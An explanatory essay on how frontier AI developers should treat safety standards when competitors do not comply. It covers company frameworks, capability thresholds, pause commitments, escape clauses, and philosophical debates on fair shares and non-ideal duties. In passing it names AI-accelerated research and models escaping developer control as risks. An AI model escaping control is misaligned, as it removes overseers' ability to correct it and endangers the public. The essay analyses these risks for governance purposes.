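# Frontier AI safety standards when some developers do not comply

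## What it means for a safety standard to keep its priority

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out practices for the most advanced models on the European market. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the number could grow. European law presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and some estimates put hundreds of models above that threshold within a few years.

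Frontier AI models can do great harm if they are misused or if their developers lose control of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the dangers that companies name most often: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. METR is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. A safety standard is any rule, voluntary or legal, that sets out what a developer must do to keep severe risks like these acceptable.

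A developer that follows a safety standard spends its own money and time, but everyone shares the added safety, including competitors that spent nothing. So the developer has to decide what to do when a major competitor ignores the standard.

### Company frameworks, joint commitments and laws

Many of the rules in force today began as company policies. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy for managing severe risks. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023 and has revised it many times. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks as of December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions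 had begun to turn parts of it into law.

Developers also make promises jointly, as in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic had already promised on its own to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The Accord urges the whole industry to take similar steps, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). In a narrower arrangement, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let US officials examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

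The remaining kind of standard is law. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Each company still chooses much of the content, but breaking a published promise can break the law. The European Union combines law and voluntary standards differently. Its AI Act is binding, and developers can choose to follow the Commission's chapter as a way to comply with part of the Act.

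A measure can move from one kind of standard to the next. Embedded evaluators began as one company's promise and became part of a joint one, and Amodei now wants legislation to include them. Frameworks as a whole took a similar route. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. How a developer treats a voluntary rule can therefore affect what legislators later require of all developers.

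### How a framework works

In a typical framework, the developer defines a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. The developer tests its models against the threshold, usually during training and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have a particular safeguard in place, such as a filter on dangerous requests or protection against theft of the model. The last part of the framework covers the case where the safeguard is missing.

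The version of OpenAI's framework that METR excerpts has two levels. A model is at the "High" level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits to not releasing such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model. Under Meta's framework, if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops developing it. As of December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

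A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first framework contained one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, kept this design. It allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the safeguards for that threshold were ready.

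The current version instead has a table that lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry responses are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The row on automated research shows how much Anthropic's own plans can differ from the industry recommendation. One way to cross this threshold is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with further acceleration likely to follow. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years otherwise would. If effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold in a doubled year. At that point Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, run ambitious security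 projects, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports that outsiders review. The industry recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a top-tier state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic's promise to delay its work until it can make such an argument applies only in certain circumstances, which depend on where its competitors stand.

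This row is no longer hypothetical. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had judged the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Informed people with access to much the same data can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. A developer could therefore lower its protection without changing its framework, by interpreting the threshold generously, and outsiders would find this hard to identify.

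### Priority, and the ways to lose it

A safety standard's priority is the weight a developer gives it when it conflicts with speed, revenue or competitive position. Without such a conflict, compliance reveals little about the standard's priority. For example, a company that would have bought good locks anyway gives up nothing by following a rule that requires them.

A recent decision at Anthropic involved a conflict between safety and speed. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to strengthen security and alignment (the work of making a model's behaviour fit human intentions). It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in a field where a few months often separate the leading American companies,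 and where Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. He added that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is fair evidence that Anthropic gave safety real weight against speed. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do when competitors do not comply, because Anthropic chose when to delay and how much to give up. A harder test would come if a competitor used those weeks to overtake it with a model that lacked the same protections.

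Priority also comes in degrees. Taken literally, a pause commitment means that a developer must not proceed with a model without the required safeguards, however large the commercial loss. A developer may instead give safety heavy weight but let a large enough loss override it. Anthropic's current policy is closer to this second approach, since it requires the company to explain in regular risk reports why it believes the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

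Those reports may draw on two measures of risk. Absolute risk is the total risk from one model or from all models together. Marginal risk is the risk one model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world where a competitor's similar model is already available. A model can be dangerous in absolute terms but add little marginal risk. Anthropic commits to acknowledging such cases openly, and requires approval from its board and its oversight trust when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

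When others do not comply, a developer can keep, relax or replace its own standard. It keeps the standard if it leaves the requirements unchanged and continues to meet them despite the disadvantage. It relaxes the standard if it lowers the requirements because others do not follow them. Suspension is a form of relaxation in which the text stays in place but the developer temporarily stops being bound by it, for instance until a competitor restores its own safeguards. Some frameworks provide for relaxation in advance through an escape clause, which lets the developer lower its safeguards if others do not match them. A developer replaces the standard if it adopts a new one, which may demand more, less, or something different.

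The reason for a change to a safety standard matters as much as its direction. In 2024 Anthropic extended the time between its main rounds of model tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders against whom one of its security levels had to protect, arguing that the models did not warrant broader protection. Both changes lowered a requirement, but neither was a relaxation in the sense that matters here, because Anthropic's stated reasons concerned the quality of testing and the size of the threat, not competitors.

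Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, is a harder case. One reason Anthropic gave for it was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen". The new version also added duties, including the regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. The rewrite therefore replaced the earlier standard, but it also relaxed the requirements on pausing before the non-compliance that would have justified relaxing them had occurred.

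### Four forms of non-compliance

A developer can ignore a standard in several ways. The clearest is breach, where a developer accepts a rule and then does not do what it requires. Some breaches are very small. Anthropic's (2026) public history of its policy lists a few from the first year, including a round of tests that ended three days late. Failing to act can also be a breach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR found only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one.

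A developer that never accepts a voluntary standard breaks no promise by ignoring it. Its models may still be just as dangerous as those of a company that signed the standard and then violated it.

Exit means that a developer accepts a standard and later abandons it. A developer can exit a voluntary commitment by announcing that it is doing so. To exit a law, it has to leave the law's jurisdiction, for example by withdrawing its models from the European market.

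The fourth form is weakening one's own rules. The developer follows its framework to the letter but edits it to require less. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, so a developer can usually do this without breaching anything. Whether this counts as non-compliance is open to dispute, because frameworks have to change as knowledge improves. It belongs on the list because people outside the company lose the safeguard's protection whether the developer edits it out or breaches it.

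Suppose one developer drops a safeguard and a second relaxes its own framework in response. If the second also counts as non-compliant, a third developer now faces two non-compliers and has more reason to relax than the second did.

### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Political philosophers have argued for decades about rules that only some people follow. Their vocabulary comes from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) distinguished ideal from non-ideal theory. Ideal theory is the study of what rules would be right, assuming that everyone does what justice demands and that conditions are favourable, meaning that society has developed far enough to achieve justice. Non-ideal theory covers cases where either assumption fails. Rawls focused mostly on ideal theory because he thought it was the only basis for systematically understanding more urgent problems, such as how to respond to injustice.

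Critics argue that an account of full compliance lets us recognise a violation but leaves open what anyone else should do about it. Similarly, the thresholds and safeguards in a typical safety framework make it possible to identify a developer that falls short, but the framework contains no instructions for that developer's competitors.

Part of the quarrel arises because people use "ideal theory" and "non-ideal theory" to mean several things. Valentini's *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* distinguishes three senses. In the first, ideal theory assumes full compliance, while non-ideal theory assumes partial compliance, where only some of those to whom a standard applies follow it. The second contrasts utopian with realistic theory, and the dispute is about how far limits on what is feasible should shape our principles. The third contrasts end-state theory, which describes the final goal, with transitional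 theory, which concerns improvements from where we are.

Calling a strict AI standard "idealistic" could mean that competitors will not follow it, that no company yet knows how to meet it (how to keep a model safe from the best-equipped states, for example), or that it sets a goal without saying how to reach it. Better engineering could solve the second problem but not the first. When some developers do not comply, the first sense is the relevant one, and it concerns the difference between full and partial compliance. Philosophers have not agreed on what exactly the compliant developers owe in that situation.

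Valentini's observation about realism, that the more human failings a theory takes as given, the more it looks like a defence of things as they are, also applies to partial compliance. In her example, justice requires the wealthy to give away 60% of their income. A theorist who treats their selfishness as fixed might recommend 1%, which they might actually pay, but the recommendation would hide how far they fell short. A safety standard that developers rewrite to suit the least willing company carries the same danger. Anthropic's two columns partly address this because the company's plans allow for what competitors may do while the industry recommendations still show the shortfall, though recommendations alone do not make anyone safer.

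### A case with five developers

A simplified case helps separate the disagreements. Suppose there are five frontier developers and one important safeguard. Each developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe without the safeguard and a 0.2% chance with it. The chances are independent, so a catastrophe at one developer doesn't affect the chance of one at another. Four developers use the safeguard and the fifth refuses. All these numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

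The total risk is 1 minus the product of each developer's chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe. If all five developers used the safeguard, that product would be 0.998⁵, or about 0.990, and the risk would be 1.0%. If none did, the product would be 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, and the risk would be 4.9%. If four used it and one refused, the product would be 0.998⁴ × 0.99, or about 0.982, and the risk would be 1.8%, with more than half of it coming from the one that refused.

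The case omits the price of the safeguard, whether the fifth developer is ahead of the others or far behind, and whether the fifth would change its mind if the other four acted differently. It also treats the chances as independent for simplicity, but in reality a thief who has learned to steal one company's model may be able to steal another's.

There are four positions on what the other four developers should do. The first is to keep the standard, because each safeguard still prevents some harm and a rule that is dropped whenever someone breaks it protects nobody for long. The second is to relax it to match their competitor, because safeguards that make careful companies fall behind may leave the least careful one at the frontier. The third is to promise to meet the standard whenever the others can be shown to meet it too. The fourth is to press for enforcement against the fifth developer,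 so that refusing the safeguard no longer brings an advantage.

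## What people owe when others do not do their part

Philosophers have studied the problem that the four careful developers face, mostly in cases of rescue, poverty and climate change. Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, describes its general form, in which many agents could prevent some harm by acting together and each knows its fair share of the work, but some choose not to do theirs. In one of his examples, fishing quotas would preserve the stock if every country kept to them. When some countries overfish, the others have to decide whether to catch their agreed amount, less, or more.

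A fair share is what an agent would have to do if everyone contributed as they should. Miller identifies three possible answers to what an agent owes when others do not do their part: a fair share and no more, more than a fair share (which philosophers call "taking up the slack"), or less. Valentini tests these answers on three cases, and each case supports a different one.

Sandra is a wealthy woman in a society where many people are very poor. She gives away the amount that would end poverty if everyone else gave their share too. Nobody else does, so her money helps only a handful of people. She could give much more with little sacrifice, and many people would think she should.

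Hugh spends five hours a week campaigning for reform, which is his fair share. Most of his fellow citizens do nothing. More campaigners would speed up reform, but extra hours from Hugh would make little difference, so he plausibly owes only five.

In a hypothetical case, Jason knows that a political activist is about to go to prison unjustly. A large protest would get the sentence revoked, but nobody else is willing to come. Protesting alone would not help the activist and would make people hostile to Jason, so it isn't obvious that he has to protest.

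Valentini concludes that no single principle fits every case, and suggests that people do what is reasonably within their power. That is hard to disagree with, because what it requires depends almost entirely on what counts as reasonable. The cases give some guidance on this. Sandra's extra money does about as much good as her first donation, Hugh's extra hours do much less good than his first five, and Jason's protest does no good unless other people join him.

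### A task of 100 units

Suppose five parties share a task that takes 100 units of work, so each party's fair share is 20 units, but one party does nothing. The task could be one where every unit helps, like delivering sacks of grain that each feed another family, or one where nothing helps until all 100 units are complete, like building a bridge.

| What each of the other four does | Total work | Benefit if every unit helps | Benefit if nothing helps below 100 |
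|---|---|---|---|
| More than its share (25 units) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Its fair share (20 units) | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Less than its share (10 units) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When every unit helps, the 80 units from the other four parties do as much good as they would have if the fifth had done its part, so none of the four can excuse doing less by claiming that its effort is pointless. The only hard question is whether each of them owes another 5 units to make up the missing 20.

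If anything less than 100 units achieves nothing, doing exactly one's fair share is the worst option, because the four do 80 units of work for no benefit. They should either do 25 units each or stop. If one party did 25 units while the other three stayed at 20, the total would be only 85. To reach 100 without the others doing more, that party would have to do 40 units, twice its share. So if there is a duty to take up the slack in this version, the four have to coordinate to fulfil it.

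The table assumes that the fifth party will certainly stay out. Suppose instead that it might return and do its 20 units, and that finishing the task is worth as much as 300 units of work. If the other four do their shares, they put in 80 units for a chance at a result worth 300. Leaving aside the fifth party's own work, this is worthwhile if the chance of its return is above 80/300, or about 27%. It can therefore make sense to do one's share of an all-or-nothing task even when others probably won't do theirs.

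The burden of taking up the slack grows quickly as more parties drop out. If five parties share 100 units of work equally, each does 20. With one defaulter, each remaining party has to do 25. With two it has to do about 33, with three 50, and with four the last party has to do all 100. Much of the philosophical debate is about whether people who were willing to do their part from the start can be morally required to do this extra work.

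### Murphy's limit on what compliers owe

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that a person's duty of beneficence, the duty to promote other people's well-being, does not grow when others fail to do their part. On a simple utilitarian view, everyone has to do as much good as they can, so a person who complies has to pick up whatever others leave undone as long as this does more good than harm. Many critics reject that view because it asks too much, but Murphy thinks this complaint does little more than defend the status quo. He sees beneficence as a shared project, and he objects that the view is unfair to people who comply, since they have to do more only because others do less.

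Murphy therefore proposes a "compliance condition". A principle of beneficence should not require more of a person as other people's expected compliance falls, and it should never require more than it would if everyone complied. In the five-party case, each complier can stop once it has borne its share of 20 units, whether one party defaults or four do.

The condition limits a person's losses but does not directly limit the amount of work. According to Speight's (2001) review of *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, people must do as much good as possible, but nobody has to end up worse off than they would be if everyone complied from now on. This can still require an enormous sacrifice. In one of Murphy's examples, his principle requires you to expose yourself to a lethal dose of radiation to stop a nuclear explosion that would otherwise kill everyone, including you.

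The best-known objection uses cases where helping takes little effort. Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, describes one from the philosopher Richard Arneson. One hundred people are drowning, and Mel and ninety-nine others are standing beside one hundred life preservers. None of the others will throw even one. If Mel owes only her fair share, she may throw a single life preserver and leave ninety-nine people to drown. Noggle finds this deeply counterintuitive and thinks any fixed cap on beneficence has the same problem, because however high the cap, someone who had reached it would be allowed to walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond. He would rather treat other people's welfare as one of a person's central life projects, which is never finished but leaves room for other projects.

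Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, tries to keep the sound part of Murphy's view without accepting such results. Murphy had conceded that a principle requiring everyone to take up the slack isn't unfair in the standard sense, because it treats everyone alike. Horton replies that treating everyone alike isn't enough. Suppose a prison warden promises extra rations for a month of extra work, then demands a second month before he will hand them over. He treats the prisoners unfairly even if he does this to all of them, because he has broken an agreement. A principle that requires compliers to take up the slack is unfair for a similar reason, since the burdens of a common task should fall equitably on everyone who ought to contribute.

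If the objection is about fairness, it can be weak or strong, and other considerations can outweigh it. In Horton's example, two passers-by, Jane and John, find two children drowning. Each could save one child with a small sacrifice, but John refuses. Murphy accepts that Jane doesn't have to save the second child. Horton says she does, because the unfairness to her is slight and a life is at stake. The unfairness would matter more if saving the second child required a large sacrifice, and at some point it could be decisive. Among the five parties, going from 20 units to 25 for an important purpose would be a minor unfairness, while going from 20 to 100 would be a major one.

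Horton's version is easier to accept than an absolute limit, but it does not specify where the duty to do more ends. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024), a partial defence of Murphy, likewise objects that people who believe in a duty to take up the slack tend not to give an account of its limits, whereas Murphy does. The article also argues that fair shares, properly understood, can ground duties to third parties that are at least as extensive as the duty to take up the slack.

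### Who is being unfair

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that compliers who do extra work are treated unfairly, but he blames the people who default. In his view, a defaulter wrongs both the people who go without help and the people who have to do the defaulter's work. Finley calls the second wrong "burden dumping". On this account, a complier can have a duty to do more and still have a legitimate complaint about having to do it.

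One of Finley's real cases is Italy's response after a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank off Lampedusa in 2013 and more than 300 people died. Italy began a naval search and rescue operation. Because of the cost, it asked other members of the European Union for help. Italy's claim that the burden was unfair was against other governments, and it did not claim that the people in the boats had no right to rescue.

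Someone who does not do their part might reply that their absence did not add to anyone else's work. Suppose six children are drowning and there are three equally good swimmers: you, Smith and Jones. Each of you can save two children easily and three at most. You save three, while Smith and Jones save none. Jones points out that if she alone had joined you, you would still have had to save three children to rescue all six. Smith can make the same argument. If both are right, then neither is responsible for your having to make the third rescue, which seems absurd.

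Finley answers that people have reasons to be willing to do their part as well as reasons to change the outcome. In his example, Smith and Jones each have one of the two ingredients of an antidote to a poison, and neither ingredient works without the other. If Jones offers hers and Smith refuses, only Smith is responsible for the victim's death. If both refuse, both are responsible, although neither could have saved the victim alone. The antidote is an all-or-nothing task, like the second version of the 100 units. Finley's argument therefore supports a duty to offer one's work even when it would achieve nothing by itself.

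A duty to take up the slack may also encourage people to default. The philosopher L. J. Cohen worried that someone who knew that others would make up the difference might feel free to do nothing. Finley replies by distinguishing two meanings of "expect". We can expect a man to do his share, in the sense that he ought to, while predicting that he won't. Our prediction can increase what the rest of us have to do, but it does not reduce what he owes. He is therefore still in the wrong if he defaults, though Finley admits that this does not settle whether people would be tempted to.

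Chahboun argues in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory* that the temptation to default has the structure of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both do it they crash. Similarly, if everyone accepts a duty to take up the slack, each party gains by being the first to make its own default irreversible.

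Suppose none of the five parties can do more than 25 units. If one party commits to defaulting, the other four can still finish the task, but if two race to do so, the remaining three can do only 75 units. Chahboun concludes that the duty works under fewer conditions than its defenders assumed, and doubts that it is an enforceable duty of justice. The size of the problem depends on what happens to defaulters afterwards. Finley leaves room for making them compensate the people who did their work, and a party that expects to owe compensation has little reason to race to default.

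### When the duty of justice weakens

Rawls thought that people have a "natural duty" to comply with just institutions and to help create those that do not yet exist, whether or not they ever agreed to. Valentini argues in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances* that when people's failure to comply causes injustice, this duty becomes less demanding as the injustice grows, although one might expect it to become more demanding.

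Her argument relies on a distinction between justice and beneficence. If Carl has paid Jenny's food delivery company for meals, he has a right to them. He can demand them, and others can make Jenny deliver. If Jenny meets a hungry stranger while travelling, she would do wrong to ignore him, but he can only ask for help, not demand it, because she would be using her own resources.

Suppose that 30% of citizens refuse to do their share of reforming an unjust institution, and that the other 70% could succeed by doing a little more than theirs. Valentini denies that justice requires the 70% to do more. The victims have a complaint against the 30% and against the institution, but the 70% have already given what they owed. Justice would require more of them if their roles included covering for one another, as colleagues' roles do in some university departments. When the stakes are high, not helping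 can be a serious wrong, but high stakes do not give the victims a right against people who already did their share. Valentini thinks those people should often do more anyway, as a matter of beneficence.

Now suppose that 70% refuse. John, a shopkeeper, could do his share of the reform by putting off refurbishing his shop. Reform needs a critical mass of supporters, and John can be almost certain that there won't be one. Asking him to make this sacrifice would be wasteful and unfair, so Valentini concludes that he is permitted to do nothing for the reform.

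She adds some qualifications. John is excused only if he can foresee, with a high degree of certainty, that his effort will be pointless. He should also signal that he is willing to do his part, unless signaling is clearly futile, because otherwise people who would all have cooperated could each stay home, believing that nobody else would. People who helped cause an injustice may have to act even without hope of success, to express regret. And since John has saved the money that reform would have cost him, beneficence can require him to give more to those in need.

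The conclusion that John owes nothing depends heavily on the assumption that reform needs a critical mass of contributors. If every contribution did some good, as in the first version of the 100 units, his share would be worth giving no matter how many others refused. Valentini concentrates on the all-or-nothing case because the justice she has in mind requires institutions that no individual can create. But her argument does not show that every duty shrinks as more people ignore it.

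Valentini's view also leads to an uncomfortable result in a case where a boulder traps a couple in a cave while tourists picnic outside. The tourists could move it together, but none is willing to help, and they all know this. The couple survives with brain damage. Valentini holds that the tourists are bad moral agents, but that none of them violated a duty to help move the boulder, because pushing alone would have been futile. Finley's treatment of the antidote suggests that all of them are responsible. His answer is more convincing, because each tourist's excuse is that the others are unwilling, and each tourist's own unwillingness helps give the others that excuse. A tourist who offered to push when nobody else would join in would have a much better excuse than one who never offered.

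### Hobbes on performing first

Jason and John would waste their efforts by acting alone. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes was concerned with a worse outcome, where a person who keeps an agreement gives others the chance to destroy him. He imagined people living without a government. They are in a condition of war, even when they aren't fighting, as long as they are known to be inclined to fight and nobody has assurance of peace.

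Hobbes thought that when two people in this condition agree to do something for each other later, the one who performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words alone are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger. Performing first could mean handing oneself over to an enemy, so he held that a reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void. A person who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others".

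This exemption is narrow. It ends once there is a power that can compel both sides to perform. It doesn't cover someone whose partner has already performed, because he no longer has to worry about going first. The suspicion must also come from something that happened after the agreement, such as a new sign that the other side will not perform, and not from a danger the party knew about when it promised. Even people who are exempt from acting must want peace and seek it wherever they have hope of getting it.

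Hobbes and Valentini also give different reasons for the exemption. Valentini lets John hold back because his sacrifice would achieve nothing, while Hobbes lets the first performer hold back because performing could ruin him, even if it would do a great deal of good. Someone who relies on Hobbes therefore has to show that compliance would put them in serious danger, not just that it would be expensive or that others are free-riding.

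### Rules designed for full compliance

Rule consequentialists take another approach. They judge an act by whether it fits the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. But the best rules for a world of full compliance can be terrible in ours. If everyone accepted a rule against all violence, nobody would need rules about self-defence, but a person who followed that rule among violent people would only help the violent.

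In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker asks which moral code would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. He uses 90% as a working figure, so the code needs rules for dealing with the other 10%. It also includes a rule that people must prevent disasters, which overrides the other rules when following them would be catastrophic.

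The 90% assumption affects what counts as a fair share. If one person in ten does nothing, the others must each do about 11% more than under full compliance to finish the same work. A sensible rule could assign these larger shares from the start. Compliers would then do more than Murphy's condition allows, but they would not be taking up unexpected slack.

Hooker's figure is somewhat arbitrary, and real compliance can be much lower. When it is, what people owe depends mostly on the rule about preventing disasters. If they read it narrowly, they may keep following rules that do no good, but a broad reading could require them to keep making up for everyone else's failures, which Murphy wanted to avoid. Hooker does limit the total sacrifice, according to Noggle. He thinks people should help those in greater need even when this adds up to a significant personal sacrifice, but they need not go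 past that threshold even to save lives.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed a more general result in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If an economy's best outcome requires several conditions to hold at once and one of them cannot hold, it is generally no longer best to satisfy the others.

A polluting industry illustrates this. Suppose buyers would pay almost 100 for the first unit of a product and 1 less for each further unit. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes 30 of pollution damage. The best output is 50 units, where buyers value the last unit at its full cost of 50, and the total net benefit is 1,250. If the government taxes the pollution at 30 per unit, competing firms will make those 50 units. A monopolist facing the same tax would make only 25 to keep its price high, for a net benefit of about 938, so competition is better when the tax is in place.

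Without the tax, competing firms ignore the damage and make 80 units, and the net benefit falls to 800. A monopolist makes 40 units, for a net benefit of 1,200. Breaking up the monopoly is therefore the right policy only if the tax is in place.

This theorem does not support a general argument for relaxing rules that others break. The best response to a broken condition may be to relax another rule, make it stricter, or leave it alone, depending on how the conditions interact. In the version of the 100-unit example where every unit helps, the parties' contributions do not interact, so the fifth party's default is no reason for the others to do less. In the all-or-nothing version, the value of each contribution depends entirely on the others, and the best response is for each of the four to do either more than its original share or nothing.

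### Where the shortfall should fall

When some people do not do their part, someone has to bear the consequences. Simon Caney, a philosopher who works on climate justice, asks, "Where should the shortfall lie?" *Non-Ideal Climate Justice* (Brandstedt, 2017) reviews his answer along with other proposals in the field. The standard responses are that compliers can keep to their original shares, do less because their duty depended on others' compliance, or do more. Caney adds relaxing some moral constraints on how people may act, and changing incentives so that more people comply in future. He would also let victims shift some burdens themselves. For example, a poor farmer threatened by climate change might be allowed to take possession of low-carbon technology as an act of civil disobedience.

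These responses differ in who bears the missing 20 units. If the four compliers keep to their shares, the people who needed the help bear the whole shortfall. If the compliers do 25 units each, they bear it themselves. Changing the incentives can move the burden back to the defaulter, although this may take time and the compliers may have to supply the resources. If the compliers do less than their shares, the shortfall grows and falls entirely on the people who needed help, who are usually the least responsible for it.

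Caney chooses between the responses by asking first which would be an acceptable and effective step towards the ideal, and then what each agent is able to do. A rich government might have to make extra cuts in emissions or pay for institutions that encourage others to comply, while the farmer would not. In Caney's approach, non-compliance can change what a particular agent should do next, but it does not change the ideal of what justice would require of everyone.

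Brandstedt warns that asking compliers to do more tests their motivation, and some may stop doing their original share as well. Other climate ethicists accept that the extra burden is unfair but think the alternative is worse. Sabine Hohl and Dominic Roser argue that compliers should still do more, because each additional effort makes it less likely that climate change will violate people's human rights.

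Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the cases. The argument for doing more is very strong in Arneson's and Horton's drowning cases, where each extra effort saves someone with little sacrifice. Jason, John and the tourists face tasks where one person acting alone achieves nothing, so they have the strongest case for holding back, provided that they offered to help and have good grounds for thinking that nobody will join them. Murphy's complaint is strongest between these extremes, when extra work would do some good but the burden on compliers keeps growing, though even then it can excuse them only from doing more than their share.

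Almost all of these cases are about helping people with a problem the helper did not create. A duty not to put others at risk may be harder to divide into shares, because each person is responsible for their own risky conduct.

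## The case for keeping the standard whatever others do

The case for keeping a safety standard whatever competitors do starts from the difference between helping people and endangering them. Unlike the bystanders in the rescue cases, a frontier developer creates the danger that its safeguards reduce. If its model helps someone build a weapon, or escapes the company's control, most victims will be people who never agreed to the risk and earn nothing from the model.

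### A duty that is not a share

Suppose five people each drive home from a party and one of them is drunk. This does not permit the other four to drink before driving. They also aren't doing the drunk driver's share by staying sober, because their sobriety doesn't make his driving any safer. Each driver has a full duty to the other people on the road, not a fifth of a shared one, so one driver's breach doesn't change the duties of the other four.

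If a safety standard mainly forbids imposing grave risks on third parties, a developer's duty to follow it is mainly a duty not to impose those risks. When the fifth developer refuses the safeguard, the other four only have to do what they would have had to do anyway, so Murphy's complaint about extra burdens on compliers gives them no reason to drop the safeguard. They do lose more by keeping it when a competitor goes without, since they may lose customers as well as money. But a haulage company that loses business to competitors with overloaded lorries isn't entitled to overload its own.

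People put at risk have a stronger claim than people who need help. In Valentini's terms, not endangering them is a duty of justice, so a pedestrian can demand it of drivers. Hobbes's exemption for the party that performs first is a poor answer to the pedestrian, because it concerns what the parties to an agreement owe each other. A developer that fears ruin may have an excuse to offer a competitor that broke their agreement, but that excuse does not apply to the public, which did not break it.

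A duty that doesn't depend on what others do can still have exceptions. It might give way in an emergency where breaking it would prevent a much worse disaster. It also covers only excessive risk, since we accept the slight danger that even careful drivers pose to others. The argument therefore applies most strongly to the parts of a standard that protect outsiders from grave harm, such as filters on weapons requests or protection against theft, and much less to a rule about the format of a report.

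### Airlines and asbestos mines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the escape clauses in company frameworks. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. The competitor's crashes do not make the airline's passengers safer, and each additional crash kills more people.

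Transport regulators compare risks to stop standards from falling. Under a principle in European transport regulation that translates as "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An AI company that measures itself against a careless competitor instead uses bad current practice as its baseline.

According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, which cost lives. The case is good evidence that competition can lead a company to break a safety standard, but hardly anyone would accept that pressure as an excuse for what Boeing did.

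The airline comparison fits AI accidents well, because a model that gives dangerous health advice harms its own users whatever other companies' models do. It fits misuse less well, because a terrorist who can already get help from one model may gain little from a second. Williams and colleagues mention that people sometimes reason this way about virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. They point out that those laboratories, unlike AI companies, are strictly regulated.

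Their asbestos example deals with this harder kind of case, where the other parties' conduct is enough to cause the harm. A man works at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. If one mine had protected him, he would still have inhaled asbestos at the other four and become ill. The same is true of each mine, so all five would escape liability for a disease they caused together under a "but-for" test, which makes a defendant liable only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. Courts in some jurisdictions drop the test in such cases and hold each company liable.

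The example is a limited guide to what developers should do. All five mines exposed the worker, while a terrorist might use one model and never touch the others. A developer whose model goes unused is more like a mine where the man never worked, though it can't know in advance that its model will go unused. Courts also decide who should pay for harm that has already happened, which is a separate question from whether a precaution was worth taking. Precautions at one mine, or even at three, would not have saved the worker, because at least two others would still have exposed him.

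The example does establish that "the others would have caused it anyway" is a weak defence for someone who took part. Williams and colleagues add that the defence may be especially weak for a company that had safeguards and then removed them because of a competitor, since adopting them showed that the company had foreseen the danger. They consider this a real legal risk in principle but do not claim to know how courts would rule.

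### Why going first can be fair

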